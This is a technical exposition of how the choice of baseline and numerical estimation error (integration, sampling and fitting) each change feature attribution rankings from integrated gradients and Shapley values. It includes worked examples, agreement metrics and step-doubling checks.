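# Telling baseline effects from estimation error in feature attribution rankings

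## Baselines, attribution rankings and the sources of disagreement

Feature attribution is a group of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input with several features, such as the fields of a loan application or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a number, such as the probability that the borrower will default. An attribution method gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to that output, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Most people sort the features by the absolute size of their scores and look only at the first few. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that these short lists are used to justify lending and healthcare decisions to the people affected. The order can change even when the model and the input stay the same, because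 the scores were calculated against a different baseline (the reference the input is compared with) or because they are only approximations.

Attribution involves a comparison because a feature's contribution is the model's output with the feature minus its output without it. Most models cannot run with a field left blank, so the analyst fills the gap with a value that stands for "feature absent", taken from another input called the baseline. It is easy to use a baseline without noticing. In a linear model, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, the obvious score for feature $i$ is $\beta_ix_i$, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) observe in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this score already assumes a comparison with $x_i=0$. For a general baseline $x'$, the score is $\beta_i(x_i-x'_i)$, which can take any size and either sign depending on $x'_i$.

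*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a hyperparameter that the analyst has to pick, and ties each choice to an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. Zero is a common choice and often an arbitrary one. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender as a feature and an all-zeros baseline. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes men as 1. Using the mean of the data as the baseline removes this dependence on coding, but it compares everyone with a person who is half male and half female. Images allow more choices of baseline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve, including black, white, the average colour, blur, random noise and shuffled pixels, and finds that their effects on explanation quality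 depend on the network and follow no general pattern.

Many analysts therefore avoid picking one point and instead average the scores over a reference distribution, a probability distribution over inputs that is often that of the training data. In practice, they draw a finite set of rows from it, called the background sample. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) interprets the resulting scores as contrastive explanations, which explain why the model gave this output rather than the outputs typical of a reference group. Analysts who choose a different group are asking a different question. For example, a patient's age may explain much of a high mortality risk relative to the whole population but very little relative to other people of the same age.

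### How two methods use the baseline

Integrated gradients is the standard method for models with a gradient, such as neural networks. For input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Integrated gradients averages the slope of the output $f$ with respect to feature $i$ along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplies that average by the feature's change, $x_i-x'_i$. The baseline therefore affects both the path and the multiplier. A feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores zero, as black pixels do with a black baseline. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

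The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the players. Here the players are the $d$ features. For any set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and all others take their baseline values. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

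where $N$ is the set of all features. An equivalent recipe is easier to picture. Start from the baseline, put the features in a random order, and switch them one by one to their actual values. Note how much the output changes when feature $i$ switches, and average that change over all possible orders. The baseline sits inside $v$, so it affects every term of the sum. These scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ too.

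With a reference distribution, $v(S)$ becomes the average output over baselines drawn from it. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows that the resulting Shapley values are the mean of the values for the individual baselines. (SHAP is the best-known software for computing Shapley scores.) This version, the marginal Shapley value, draws the absent features without regard to the present ones. The conditional Shapley value instead draws them from their distribution given the present ones. For example, if the applicant's income is known to be high, it uses a house price typical of high earners. Two analysts with the same data can therefore get a different $v$ if one uses the marginal version and the other uses the conditional version.

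### A new baseline is a new target

Once the model, input, method and baseline are fixed, each feature has one exact score, its target value, which an estimator approximates. Changing the baseline changes the target value itself. Hwang and colleagues include the background distribution in the estimand, the quantity being estimated. Two baselines can therefore produce different rankings that are both correct.

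Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a very small example. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. From the baseline $(0,0)$, the path runs along $(\alpha,\alpha)$, the slope in each direction is $\alpha$, and each feature scores $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12$. From the baseline $(1,0)$, only the second feature changes, so the scores are $0$ and $1$ and the features are no longer tied. Both results are free of error. The first divides the credit for switching on both features, while the second gives the credit for switching on feature 2 when feature 1 is already on.

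In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) took a network that classifies handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and built a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0, adjusting the first layer so that both give the same output for the same picture. Integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline produced different maps for the two networks, which the researchers counted as a failure of the method. But zero is black in the first coding and white in the second, so one run compared the digit with a black image and the other with a white one. When the baseline was the darkest value in each dataset, the maps agreed. The danger they describe is still real, because a user who leaves the baseline at zero has no reason to suspect that its meaning has changed.

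Herren and colleagues give a three-feature example of a full reordering. For the model $f=-2X_1+1.5X_2+0.5X_3$ and the input $(1,1,1)$, a baseline of zeros gives Shapley values of −2, 1.5 and 0.5, so the order by absolute size is $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$. A reference distribution of independent normal variables with mean zero gives the same values, because only the means matter for a linear model with independent features.

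Now suppose we use conditional Shapley values and the reference distribution has correlations of 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, 0.5 between $X_1$ and $X_3$, and 0.75 between $X_2$ and $X_3$. Every mean is still zero and every variance is 1. Learning that $X_1=1$ raises the expected value of $X_2$ to 0.9 and of $X_3$ to 0.5, so $v(\{1\})=-2+1.35+0.25=-0.4$. We compute the values of the other sets in the same way.

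| Features known to equal 1 | Expected output $v(S)$ |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| $X_1$ | −0.400 |
| $X_2$ | 0.075 |
| $X_3$ | 0.625 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | −0.171 |
| $X_1$ and $X_3$ | 0.150 |
| $X_2$ and $X_3$ | 0.400 |
| all three | 0 |

For the third feature, the Shapley formula gives $\tfrac13(0.625)+\tfrac16(0.150+0.400)+\tfrac16(0.400-0.075)+\tfrac13(0+0.171)=0.411$. The first two features score −0.387 and −0.024. (The published table gives −0.03 for $X_2$, a small slip that does not affect the order.) $X_3$ has moved from last place to first, and $X_2$ from second place to last. The calculation used no sampling or numerical integration, so estimation error did not cause these changes.

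The conditioning causes the change here, since marginal filling with the correlated distribution would give −2, 1.5 and 0.5 again. But changing the baseline alone can also reorder the features of the same model. If the training data have means of 0.8, 0 and 0, the mean baseline gives scores of −0.4, 1.5 and 0.5, and $X_1$ drops from first place to third. Zero and the mean are probably the two most common baselines for tabular data.

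Conditioning can also eliminate a ranking. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider conditional Shapley values computed directly from the rows of a training set. If no other row shares any value with the input, which is normal for continuous measurements, then knowing the value of any one feature identifies the input. The first feature in each order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same score, even a feature that the model ignores.

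### What the computer adds

Exact target values are a luxury of small examples. Shapley values need $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, and the integral in integrated gradients rarely has a closed form. What the software returns is

*estimate = target value for this baseline + discretization error + Monte Carlo error + fitting error.*

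Discretization error comes from replacing the path integral with a finite sum. It is deterministic, so the same number of steps gives the same error every time, and it can be substantial when the gradient changes sharply along the path. Monte Carlo error is the random error from sampling coalitions (the sets $S$), background rows or points on the path. Fitting error occurs when the scores come from a regression or a trained explainer that has not reached its best solution. Not every method has all three. Integrated gradients with one baseline and evenly spaced steps has only discretization error, while some algorithms for linear models and decision trees compute marginal Shapley values exactly for a given background sample. Whether an error counts as Monte Carlo or fitting error can also be a matter of convention. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, fits a weighted regression to randomly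 drawn coalitions, so sampling error affects the fitted scores.

Monte Carlo error alone can change all of the top three features in an attribution ranking. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, a credit model rejects an applicant, and the explanation ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run with the same trained model, applicant and reference distribution ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest instead.

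Subtracting the estimates for two baselines $b_1$ and $b_2$ shows why a raw comparison is hard to interpret. Write $\hat\phi_i$ for the estimate, $\phi_i$ for the target value and $e_i$ for the sum of the three errors:

$$\hat\phi_i(b_2)-\hat\phi_i(b_1)=\big[\phi_i(b_2)-\phi_i(b_1)\big]+\big[e_i(b_2)-e_i(b_1)\big].$$

Only the first bracket is an effect of the baseline. Using more samples or finer steps shrinks the second bracket but does not change the first.

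The declared baseline determines which variation counts as estimation error and which as a change of target. Suppose the software draws 100 rows from the training data. If the stated reference distribution is the whole training set, the choice of rows adds Monte Carlo error. If the analyst declares those 100 rows to be the reference, the choice adds no error, but replacing the rows changes the target. The same issue arises when K-means clustering compresses the background into a few representative points. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. On a dataset of consumer loans, however, the K-means scores were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-background scores as the scores from random rows were, so the explanations were stable around a different target.

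### Comparing two rankings

The usual measures of agreement are easiest to follow on an example. The scores below are invented, for a credit model with five features.

| Feature | Score, zero baseline | Score, mean baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Debt | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Credit history | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Savings | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.05 |

By absolute size, the zero baseline gives the order income, debt, history, savings, age. The mean baseline gives debt, income, savings, history, age.

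The top-k set contains the k features with the largest scores. For k = 3, it is {income, debt, history} under the zero baseline and {debt, income, savings} under the mean baseline. Top-k overlap is the number of shared features divided by k, here 2/3. The Jaccard index divides the same number by the size of the two sets' union, here 2/4 = 0.5. An overlap of $o$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $o/(2-o)$, so the two measures carry the same information, but their values are not interchangeable. Both ignore the order of features within the set.

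Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the ranks of all the features. Without ties it equals $1-6\sum_i D_i^2/(d(d^2-1))$, where $D_i$ is the change in feature $i$'s rank. Here four features have each moved one place, so the correlation is $1-24/120=0.8$. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) also uses a simpler measure, the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, which is 8 out of 10 here.

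Rank-biased overlap gives the top of the list more weight. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced it in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, with search-engine results among the intended uses. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the first $\ell$ places of the two lists have in common. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use for attributions,

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^dA_d,\qquad p=1-\tfrac1d .$$

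For five features, $p$ is 0.8. The shares are 0, 1, 2/3, 1 and 1, and the formula gives 0.76. A smaller $p$ puts even more weight on the first places, so values can be compared only when $p$ and the number of features are the same.

The measures part ways once the two swaps happen separately. Each row below compares the zero-baseline order with a changed version of itself.

| Change to the order | Top-3 overlap | Top-3 Jaccard | Spearman | RBO |
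| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both swaps, as above | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Income and debt swap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| History and savings swap | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Savings and age swap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Spearman correlation is 0.9 after any single swap, wherever it occurs. The Jaccard index changes only when a feature enters or leaves the top three. Rank-biased overlap changes most when a different feature takes first place, although that swap leaves the top-3 set intact. The measures can differ more on long lists. *MCIR* (2026) notes that a well-preserved top set can coincide with poor agreement over the complete ranking, because features further down have changed places. A correlation over hundreds of minor features is not relevant to a claim about the top three.

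### Moved scores, changed gaps, changed order

"The baseline changed the explanation" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest is that the scores changed. In the example, the score for one feature, income, fell from 0.50 to 0.35.

A claim about a gap concerns two features under each baseline. The gap is the difference between their scores, or between the absolute values of their scores if the ranking uses absolute values. It stays the same if both features gain or lose the same amount. A gap can also change a great deal without changing the order. Herren and colleagues also give an example of this, with $f=-2\sin X_1+1.5|X_2|+0.125X_3^2$ at $(1,1,1)$. The scores are −1.68, 0.31 and 0.00 under independent normal variables, and −1.68, 1.50 and 0.12 under a baseline of zeros. When the features are ranked by absolute value, the gap between first and second place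 shrinks from 1.37 to 0.18, but the order stays the same.

The order of features changes only if the difference between two features' scores changes sign, and the top-k set changes only if this happens between a feature inside the set and one outside it. When scores are close together, a very small change may be enough. Hwang and colleagues compared repeated runs on the consumer-loan data, using reference levels from artificial random explanations. The distance between whole score vectors exceeded its reference level in about 0% of comparisons, while the top-3 Jaccard distance exceeded its reference level in up to 49%, depending on the model. The top three features can therefore change even when the scores change little on average.

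In the credit example, which features make the top three depends on the gap between credit history and savings, which is 0.05 under the zero baseline and −0.05 under the mean. An estimator whose error in that gap can exceed 0.05 could put savings in third place even under the zero baseline.

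## Integration error in path-based attributions

Integrated gradients with evenly spaced steps has no random error, but discretization error alone can put the features in the wrong order. The size of that error depends on the baseline, so it can be mistaken for a baseline effect or hide one.

### From an integral to a sum

Write $\Delta_i=x_i-x'_i$ for the distance between feature $i$ and its baseline value, and $g_i(\alpha)$ for the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path. The target value is $\Delta_i\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$. Software picks $m$ points on the path and averages the slopes it finds there:

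$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}g_i(\alpha_k).$$

Each point requires one backward pass through the network, which gives the slopes for all features at once. The right-endpoint rule cuts the path into $m$ equal steps and evaluates the slope at the end of each, so $\alpha_k=k/m$. The left-endpoint rule uses the start of each step, and the midpoint rule uses the middle. All three approximate the same value, so switching between them changes only the error.

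To bound the error of the right-endpoint rule, take a single step of length $1/m$. The rule uses the slope at the end of the step for the whole step. Suppose $g_i$ changes at a rate of at most $M_i$ per unit of $\alpha$. At a distance $t$ before the end of the step, the true slope differs from the one used by at most $M_it$, so the step contributes an error of at most $\int_0^{1/m}M_it\,dt=M_i/(2m^2)$. Adding up $m$ steps and multiplying by $|\Delta_i|$ gives

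$$|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\le\frac{|\Delta_i|\,M_i}{2m}.$$

The rate $M_i$ grows with the length of the path, because a longer path covers more distance per unit of $\alpha$. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in input space, then $M_i\le L\lVert\Delta\rVert$, where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the distance from baseline to input. The bound then becomes $L\,|\Delta_i|\,\lVert\Delta\rVert/(2m)$. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) gives the matching bound for the sum of all the scores, $L\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/(2m)$. Doubling the number of steps halves these bounds, and doubling the distance to the baseline quadruples them.

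For a smooth slope, the error is close to $\Delta_i\,[g_i(1)-g_i(0)]/(2m)$. The right-endpoint rule therefore overestimates a feature's average slope when the slope rises towards the input and underestimates it when the slope falls. Neighbouring features in a ranking can have errors of opposite sign, and the gap between their attributions is then off by the sum of the errors' magnitudes.

The midpoint rule is more accurate on smooth functions. If the slope changes at a constant rate within a step, the errors in the two halves of the step cancel exactly. The remaining error comes from the curvature of $g_i$ and is at most $|\Delta_i|\max|g_i''|/(24m^2)$. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) tests this rate on a smooth formula for the activity around a topic on the social network Bluesky, with 10,000 users as the features and known exact scores. The relative error fell from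 0.4% with 5 points to 0.1% with 10 and about 0.0001% with 300, in line with $1/m^2$.

Neural networks are often less smooth than that. In a network built from ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it, the slope jumps wherever the path crosses a threshold. At a jump $g_i''$ does not exist, and the midpoint rule's error can shrink as slowly as $1/m$. If $V_i$ is the total amount the slope rises and falls along the path, the error is at most $|\Delta_i|V_i/m$ for an endpoint rule and half that for the midpoint rule.

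Exact integration is possible for some models. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights its points unevenly, integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly with $m$ points. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, built a graph neural network entirely from polynomial operations to use this property. With four blocks, the slope along the path has degree at most 15, so eight points are enough. The guarantee does not cover networks with ReLU units or attention, nor scores for softmax probabilities. ExactLine is an exact method for piecewise linear networks, but Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, put the number of gradient evaluations it needs at about 14,000 per image for large models.

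### Equal steps, unequal errors

Two baselines compared using the same number of steps can have different error bounds, because the bound depends on both the distance from the baseline to the input and the variation of the gradient along the path. A baseline twice as far away needs about four times as many steps for the same bound, even if $L$ is the same along both paths.

$L$ usually differs between the two paths because they cross different regions of the input space. Swain and Singhi measured how fast the gradients of the image classifier Inception-v3 change along two kinds of path. On the straight path used by integrated gradients, they changed fastest at about $\alpha=0.1$, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to detect something in it. On a path that gradually sharpens a blurred version of the picture, they changed fastest at about $\alpha=0.8$.

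Niwarthana and colleagues found an even larger contrast in a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. They compared the straight line from a healthy person's genotype to the patient's with a route that passes through the genotypes of real people in the training data. From one step to the next, the gradient's variance was 0.87 on the straight line and 0.09 on the other route. (A new route also changes the target values, as a new baseline does, so integration error need not explain why the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.41.)

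*XU-RS* (2026), which explains an uncertainty measure for language models, sets the number of integration points separately for each baseline. It uses 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, 28% of what 2,048 points for every baseline would have required.

### A change of order that ten steps hide

A model with two features is enough to show the damage. Take

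$$F=-0.05x_1+2.05x_2+x_1^2-x_2^2$$

at the input $(1,1)$, with the baseline $(0,0)$. At the point $(\alpha,\alpha)$ the slopes are $g_1=-0.05+2\alpha$ and $g_2=2.05-2\alpha$. The average of $\alpha$ over the path is 0.5, so the exact scores are 0.95 and 1.05, and $x_2$ ranks first.

Ten right-endpoint steps use $\alpha=0.1,0.2,\dots,1$, whose average is 0.55. The scores come out as $-0.05+1.10=1.05$ and $2.05-1.10=0.95$. The two features have traded places.

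With the baseline moved to $(0.5,0.5)$, the slopes along the path are $0.95+\alpha$ and $1.05-\alpha$, and each feature moves by only 0.5. The exact scores are $0.5\times1.45=0.725$ and $0.5\times0.55=0.275$, while a right-endpoint sum with ten steps gives 0.75 and 0.25.

| Baseline | Calculation | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | exact | 0.950 | 1.050 | 2.000 | $x_2$ |
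| (0, 0) | 10 steps | 1.050 | 0.950 | 2.000 | $x_1$ |
| (0.5, 0.5) | exact | 0.725 | 0.275 | 1.000 | $x_1$ |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 10 steps | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.000 | $x_1$ |

Changing the baseline changes the true order from $x_2$ first to $x_1$ first, but an analyst who uses ten steps sees $x_1$ first both times and concludes that the ranking is robust. The errors also follow the bound, since the second baseline is half as far from the input and its error of 0.025 is a quarter of the first baseline's 0.1.

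The choice of integration rule matters just as much here. From $(0,0)$, ten left-endpoint steps give 0.85 and 1.15, which are in the right order but have three times the true gap. A single midpoint step gives the exact answer because both slopes are linear in $\alpha$, which is rarely true in a real network.

### The completeness check and its blind spot

Most users judge their step count by completeness, comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x)-f(x')$. Swain and Singhi cite the original integrated gradients paper's advice to check that the sum is within 5% of the output difference and to add steps if it is not.

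In the example above, the error on this test is zero with ten steps, and it would also be zero with one. Feng and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Multiplying each feature's slope by $\Delta_i$ and summing over the features gives $dF/d\alpha$, the rate at which the output changes along the path. The completeness error is therefore the integration error for $dF/d\alpha$. From the baseline $(0,0)$, the slope of $x_1$ rises as fast as the slope of $x_2$ falls, so the output rises at a constant rate of 2. Any rule integrates a constant correctly, however large its errors on the two features separately.

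Feng and colleagues cite their theorem to justify using completeness error as a proxy for integration error. This works for the total, but a ranking depends on individual scores. Swain and Singhi are more cautious and treat completeness error as a lower bound on the true error, because positive and negative feature errors partly cancel in the sum. A large completeness error is a good reason to add steps, but a small one is only weak evidence that the third and fourth features are in the right order.

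Even without cancellation, the 5% tolerance can be too loose for a ranking. In the example, it allows an error of 0.1 from the first baseline, equal to the gap between the features. It allows 0.05 from the second baseline, where the output difference is only 1. The percentage error also becomes unstable when the baseline's output is close to the input's. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids this instability by summing the absolute errors over many inputs and dividing by the sum of the absolute output differences.

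Michiels and colleagues use a path that respects known causal links between features, which adds a second numerical approximation. With 100 steps, their completeness error on synthetic data was between 0.1% and 0.2%. They argue that an error of this kind is unlikely to affect their results, which depend only on rankings. They may well be right about their data, but a small total error does not limit the errors in individual scores, so the completeness check alone does not support their argument. They would also need to compare rankings at different step counts.

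Rescaling the scores so that they add up correctly does not fix errors in their ranking either. It multiplies every score by the same factor, which removes the completeness error but leaves the order unchanged.

### Why new seeds and bootstrapping miss it

Changing the seed does not change the discretization error, so otherwise identical runs agree exactly. The noise floor, defined as the disagreement between such runs, is therefore zero, and any difference between the attributions from two baselines exceeds it. An analyst who compares a baseline change only with this noise floor will count all of the integration error as a baseline effect.

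Bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times to put an interval around an average, has the same weakness. Each input's integration error is the same in every resample. Adding more inputs narrows the interval, possibly around the wrong value.

The main result of *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) is a difference in the similarity of attributions inside a language model, calculated with seven integration steps. A robustness check repeats the analysis with fewer steps.

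| Steps | Mean difference | 95% bootstrap interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |

The intervals for three and four steps do not overlap, although only the number of steps changed. Someone who stopped at three steps would have reported a difference less than half the final estimate, with an interval that excludes it.

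Averaging over a reference distribution does not remove integration error, because each baseline adds its own error and errors of the same sign do not cancel in the mean. Drawing a new background sample for each run makes the scores vary, but that variation comes from the choice of rows and does not measure the integration error the runs share.

### Doubling the steps

The remedy is to rerun each baseline with twice as many steps and look at the gaps that decide the top-k set, which are those between the lowest-ranked features inside the set and the highest-ranked ones outside it. The two-feature example with $k=1$ has only one such gap, which the table shows for the baseline $(0,0)$ and right-endpoint steps.

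| Steps | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Gap, $x_2-x_1$ | Change from previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0500 | 0.9500 | −0.100 | |
| 20 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.9750 | 1.0250 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 80 | 0.9625 | 1.0375 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

When the error falls as $1/m$, the change at the last doubling of $m$ is about equal to the error that remains. At 80 steps the gap is 0.075 and the remaining error about 0.025, so $x_2$ is safely ahead. At 40 steps the gap only equaled the remaining error, so it was too early to stop. For a midpoint rule on a smooth function, the remaining error is about a third of the last change.

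The other baseline, $(0.5,0.5)$, needs far less computation. The gap in favour of $x_1$ is 0.500 with 10 steps and 0.475 with 20, so one doubling is enough. Each baseline can have its own step count, because the comparison requires only that both errors be small. Doubling the steps of an endpoint rule reuses the old points, so going from $m$ to $2m$ steps takes only $m$ more gradient evaluations.

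Seeing little change after doubling the number of steps once can be misleading, because two coarse grids may both miss a narrow spike in the slope and so agree with each other. In the introspection study, the estimates with two and three steps were both 0.10, but using four steps tripled the estimate. It is safer to keep doubling until the boundary gap has held steady over two doublings in a row.

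*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, uses a version of this check. It correlates the scores and, separately, the rankings from $m$ steps with those from $2m$, and plots the completeness error. The test covers 50 random targets and 50 with especially large prediction errors. Completeness still varied a good deal at four steps, and *GNN-VIEW* recommends eight steps for users with their own graphics processor. A correlation over all inputs is a weaker test than the boundary gap, because it can be close to 1 while the features in places $k$ and $k+1$ are still swapping.

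Step doubling also assumes that the path stays the same when the number of steps changes. This assumption fails for guided integrated gradients, a variant that builds its path step by step to avoid regions with steep gradients. Swain and Singhi found that the method's average relative completeness error fell only from 0.79 with 16 points to 0.61 with 128.

### Moving the points

Evenly spaced steps waste effort where the slope barely changes. Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, was an early attempt to place the points better. It starts from an approximate error bound for the left-endpoint rule with unequal steps,

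$$\tfrac12\sum_k|g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k)^2 ,$$

where $g'$ is the rate at which the slope changes. They estimated the average $|g'|$ from 200 ImageNet photographs with 128 points each, let a numerical optimiser choose the points that minimise the bound, and reused those points for every other image. (For many points, the best density is proportional to the square root of $|g'|$.)

On Inception-v3 with 16 points, the new spacing reduced the relative completeness error of integrated gradients from 0.71 to 0.40. With 128 points, the errors were nearly the same, 0.066 and 0.065. The spacing is tuned for one model and one kind of path, so a spacing tuned on paths from a black image may work poorly on paths from a white image or the dataset mean. An analyst comparing baselines would have to retune it for each one.

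Respacing the points can also test for integration error. Niwarthana and colleagues note that changing the speed of travel along a fixed path does not change the exact integral. If a new spacing changes the top-k set, the change must therefore come from integration error.

Another option is to draw the path points at random. Expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over a reference distribution, does this by sampling a baseline and a value of $\alpha$ together in each draw, as Michiels and colleagues describe it. The estimate is then unbiased, and the integration error becomes Monte Carlo error, which can be measured by repeating the run.

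Random sampling converges more slowly, at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$. In the two-feature example with baseline $(0,0)$, the gap at a random point is $2.1-4\alpha$, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.15. Averaging ten points reduces the standard deviation to 0.37, so $x_1$ ranks first in about four runs in ten. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 3,300 random points, whereas the right-endpoint rule reaches an error of 0.02 with 100. The completeness error is still zero in every run, but the results vary between runs, so the analyst can see that the order is uncertain.

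A compromise is to divide the path into $m$ equal steps and draw one random point within each. The estimate remains unbiased, and with ten points in the example, its standard deviation falls from 0.37 to 0.037. Nearly every run then gives the correct order, and the variation across seeds still shows how large the error is.

### How many steps real models need

The most detailed measurements of top-k overlap come from Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. They score chains of neurons rather than input features, integrating along the same straight line from baseline to input. The scores of all chains that start at a pixel add up to that pixel's integrated gradients score. They tested a small classifier of handwritten digits on 1,012 images of the digit 3, using a black baseline and scoring the 16,384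 chains that run through a single neuron. They used the 512-step result as the reference and compared it with coarser runs, starting from 8 steps.

With 64 steps, the overlap with the reference was above 0.9 on the vast majority of images for the top 10, 100 and 1,000 chains. The completeness error was below 1% of the output difference even at 8 steps, so the coarsest run would have passed the 5% rule. But on 179 images, every chain scored exactly zero at 8 steps because the neuron was inactive at every sampled point. With 16 steps, this happened on 38 images.

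Larger models need more steps. The table collects completeness errors from three studies, all of them subject to the cancellation described above.

| Source | Model | Completeness error by number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | ViT-B/16, pill-bottle images | 128: 1.8%; 256: 0.9%; 512: 0.2% |
| Niwarthana and colleagues | Parkinson's model, straight path | 10: 0.052; 50: 0.011 (normalised) |
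| Swain and Singhi | Inception-v3, evenly spaced points | 16: 71%; 32: 37%; 64: 17%; 128: 6.6% |

The Parkinson's figures fall almost fivefold with five times as many steps, close to the $1/m$ rate. Michiels and colleagues saw the same rate with their causal method: the error roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. For Inception-v3, 128 evenly spaced points still failed the 5% rule on average, although Swain and Singhi describe 20 to 1,000 as the usual range.

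No single number of steps is safe for every input, even with one model and one baseline. Liu and colleagues computed path-based attributions for the image classifier ViT-B/16 on four classes of picture, using 512 steps and the mean ImageNet image as the baseline. The completeness error was 0.05% for mailbags and 1.1% for convertibles.

Measures of explanation quality are a poor substitute for these checks. *FRInGe* (2026) compared integrated gradients with 100, 200 and 300 Gauss–Legendre points on 64 ImageNet images, again with Inception-v3, and the quality comparisons were inconclusive. The attributions may have converged by 100 points, or the quality measures may be too insensitive to detect the remaining changes.

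How much integration error matters also depends on the other sources of uncertainty. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* uses 30 midpoint steps by default because the error at that setting, about 0.0001, is far below the variation of about 0.03 between its random samples of users. A fixed-baseline comparison has no such sampling variation, so its integration error has to be small relative to the baseline effect.

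The digit classifier is a borderline case. Liu and colleagues also compared the black baseline with grey, white and mean-image baselines, using 64 steps, and found top-k overlaps generally above 0.8. They call the integration error at 64 steps negligible, which is true relative to the scores, since the errors were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical chain's score. The error matters more for the ranking. An overlap of 0.9 between step counts allows 100 of the top 1,000 chains to differ, so part of the disagreement between baselines could come from integration error. Repeating the baseline comparison with 512 steps would show how much.

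## Sampling and fitting error in Shapley and surrogate attributions

Most Shapley software samples coalitions at random, so its scores vary slightly from run to run. Repeating the run therefore reveals this sampling error, unlike the error from evenly spaced integration steps, which is the same every time. Repetition does not reveal all error, because analysts often reuse the same background rows and some fitting procedures give the same wrong answer in every run.

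### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling applies the switching recipe for Shapley values to a random sample of orders instead of all $d!$. After $n$ draws, the estimated score of feature $i$ is the average of the $n$ output changes when that feature switches. Each draw needs $d-1$ new evaluations of $v$, because the outputs for the baseline and the full input are the same every time.

The draws are independent, so the standard error of feature $i$'s score is $s_i/\sqrt n$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature's recorded changes. The standard error of the gap between two features' scores is calculated from the differences between their changes within each draw, because the errors of the two features are usually correlated.

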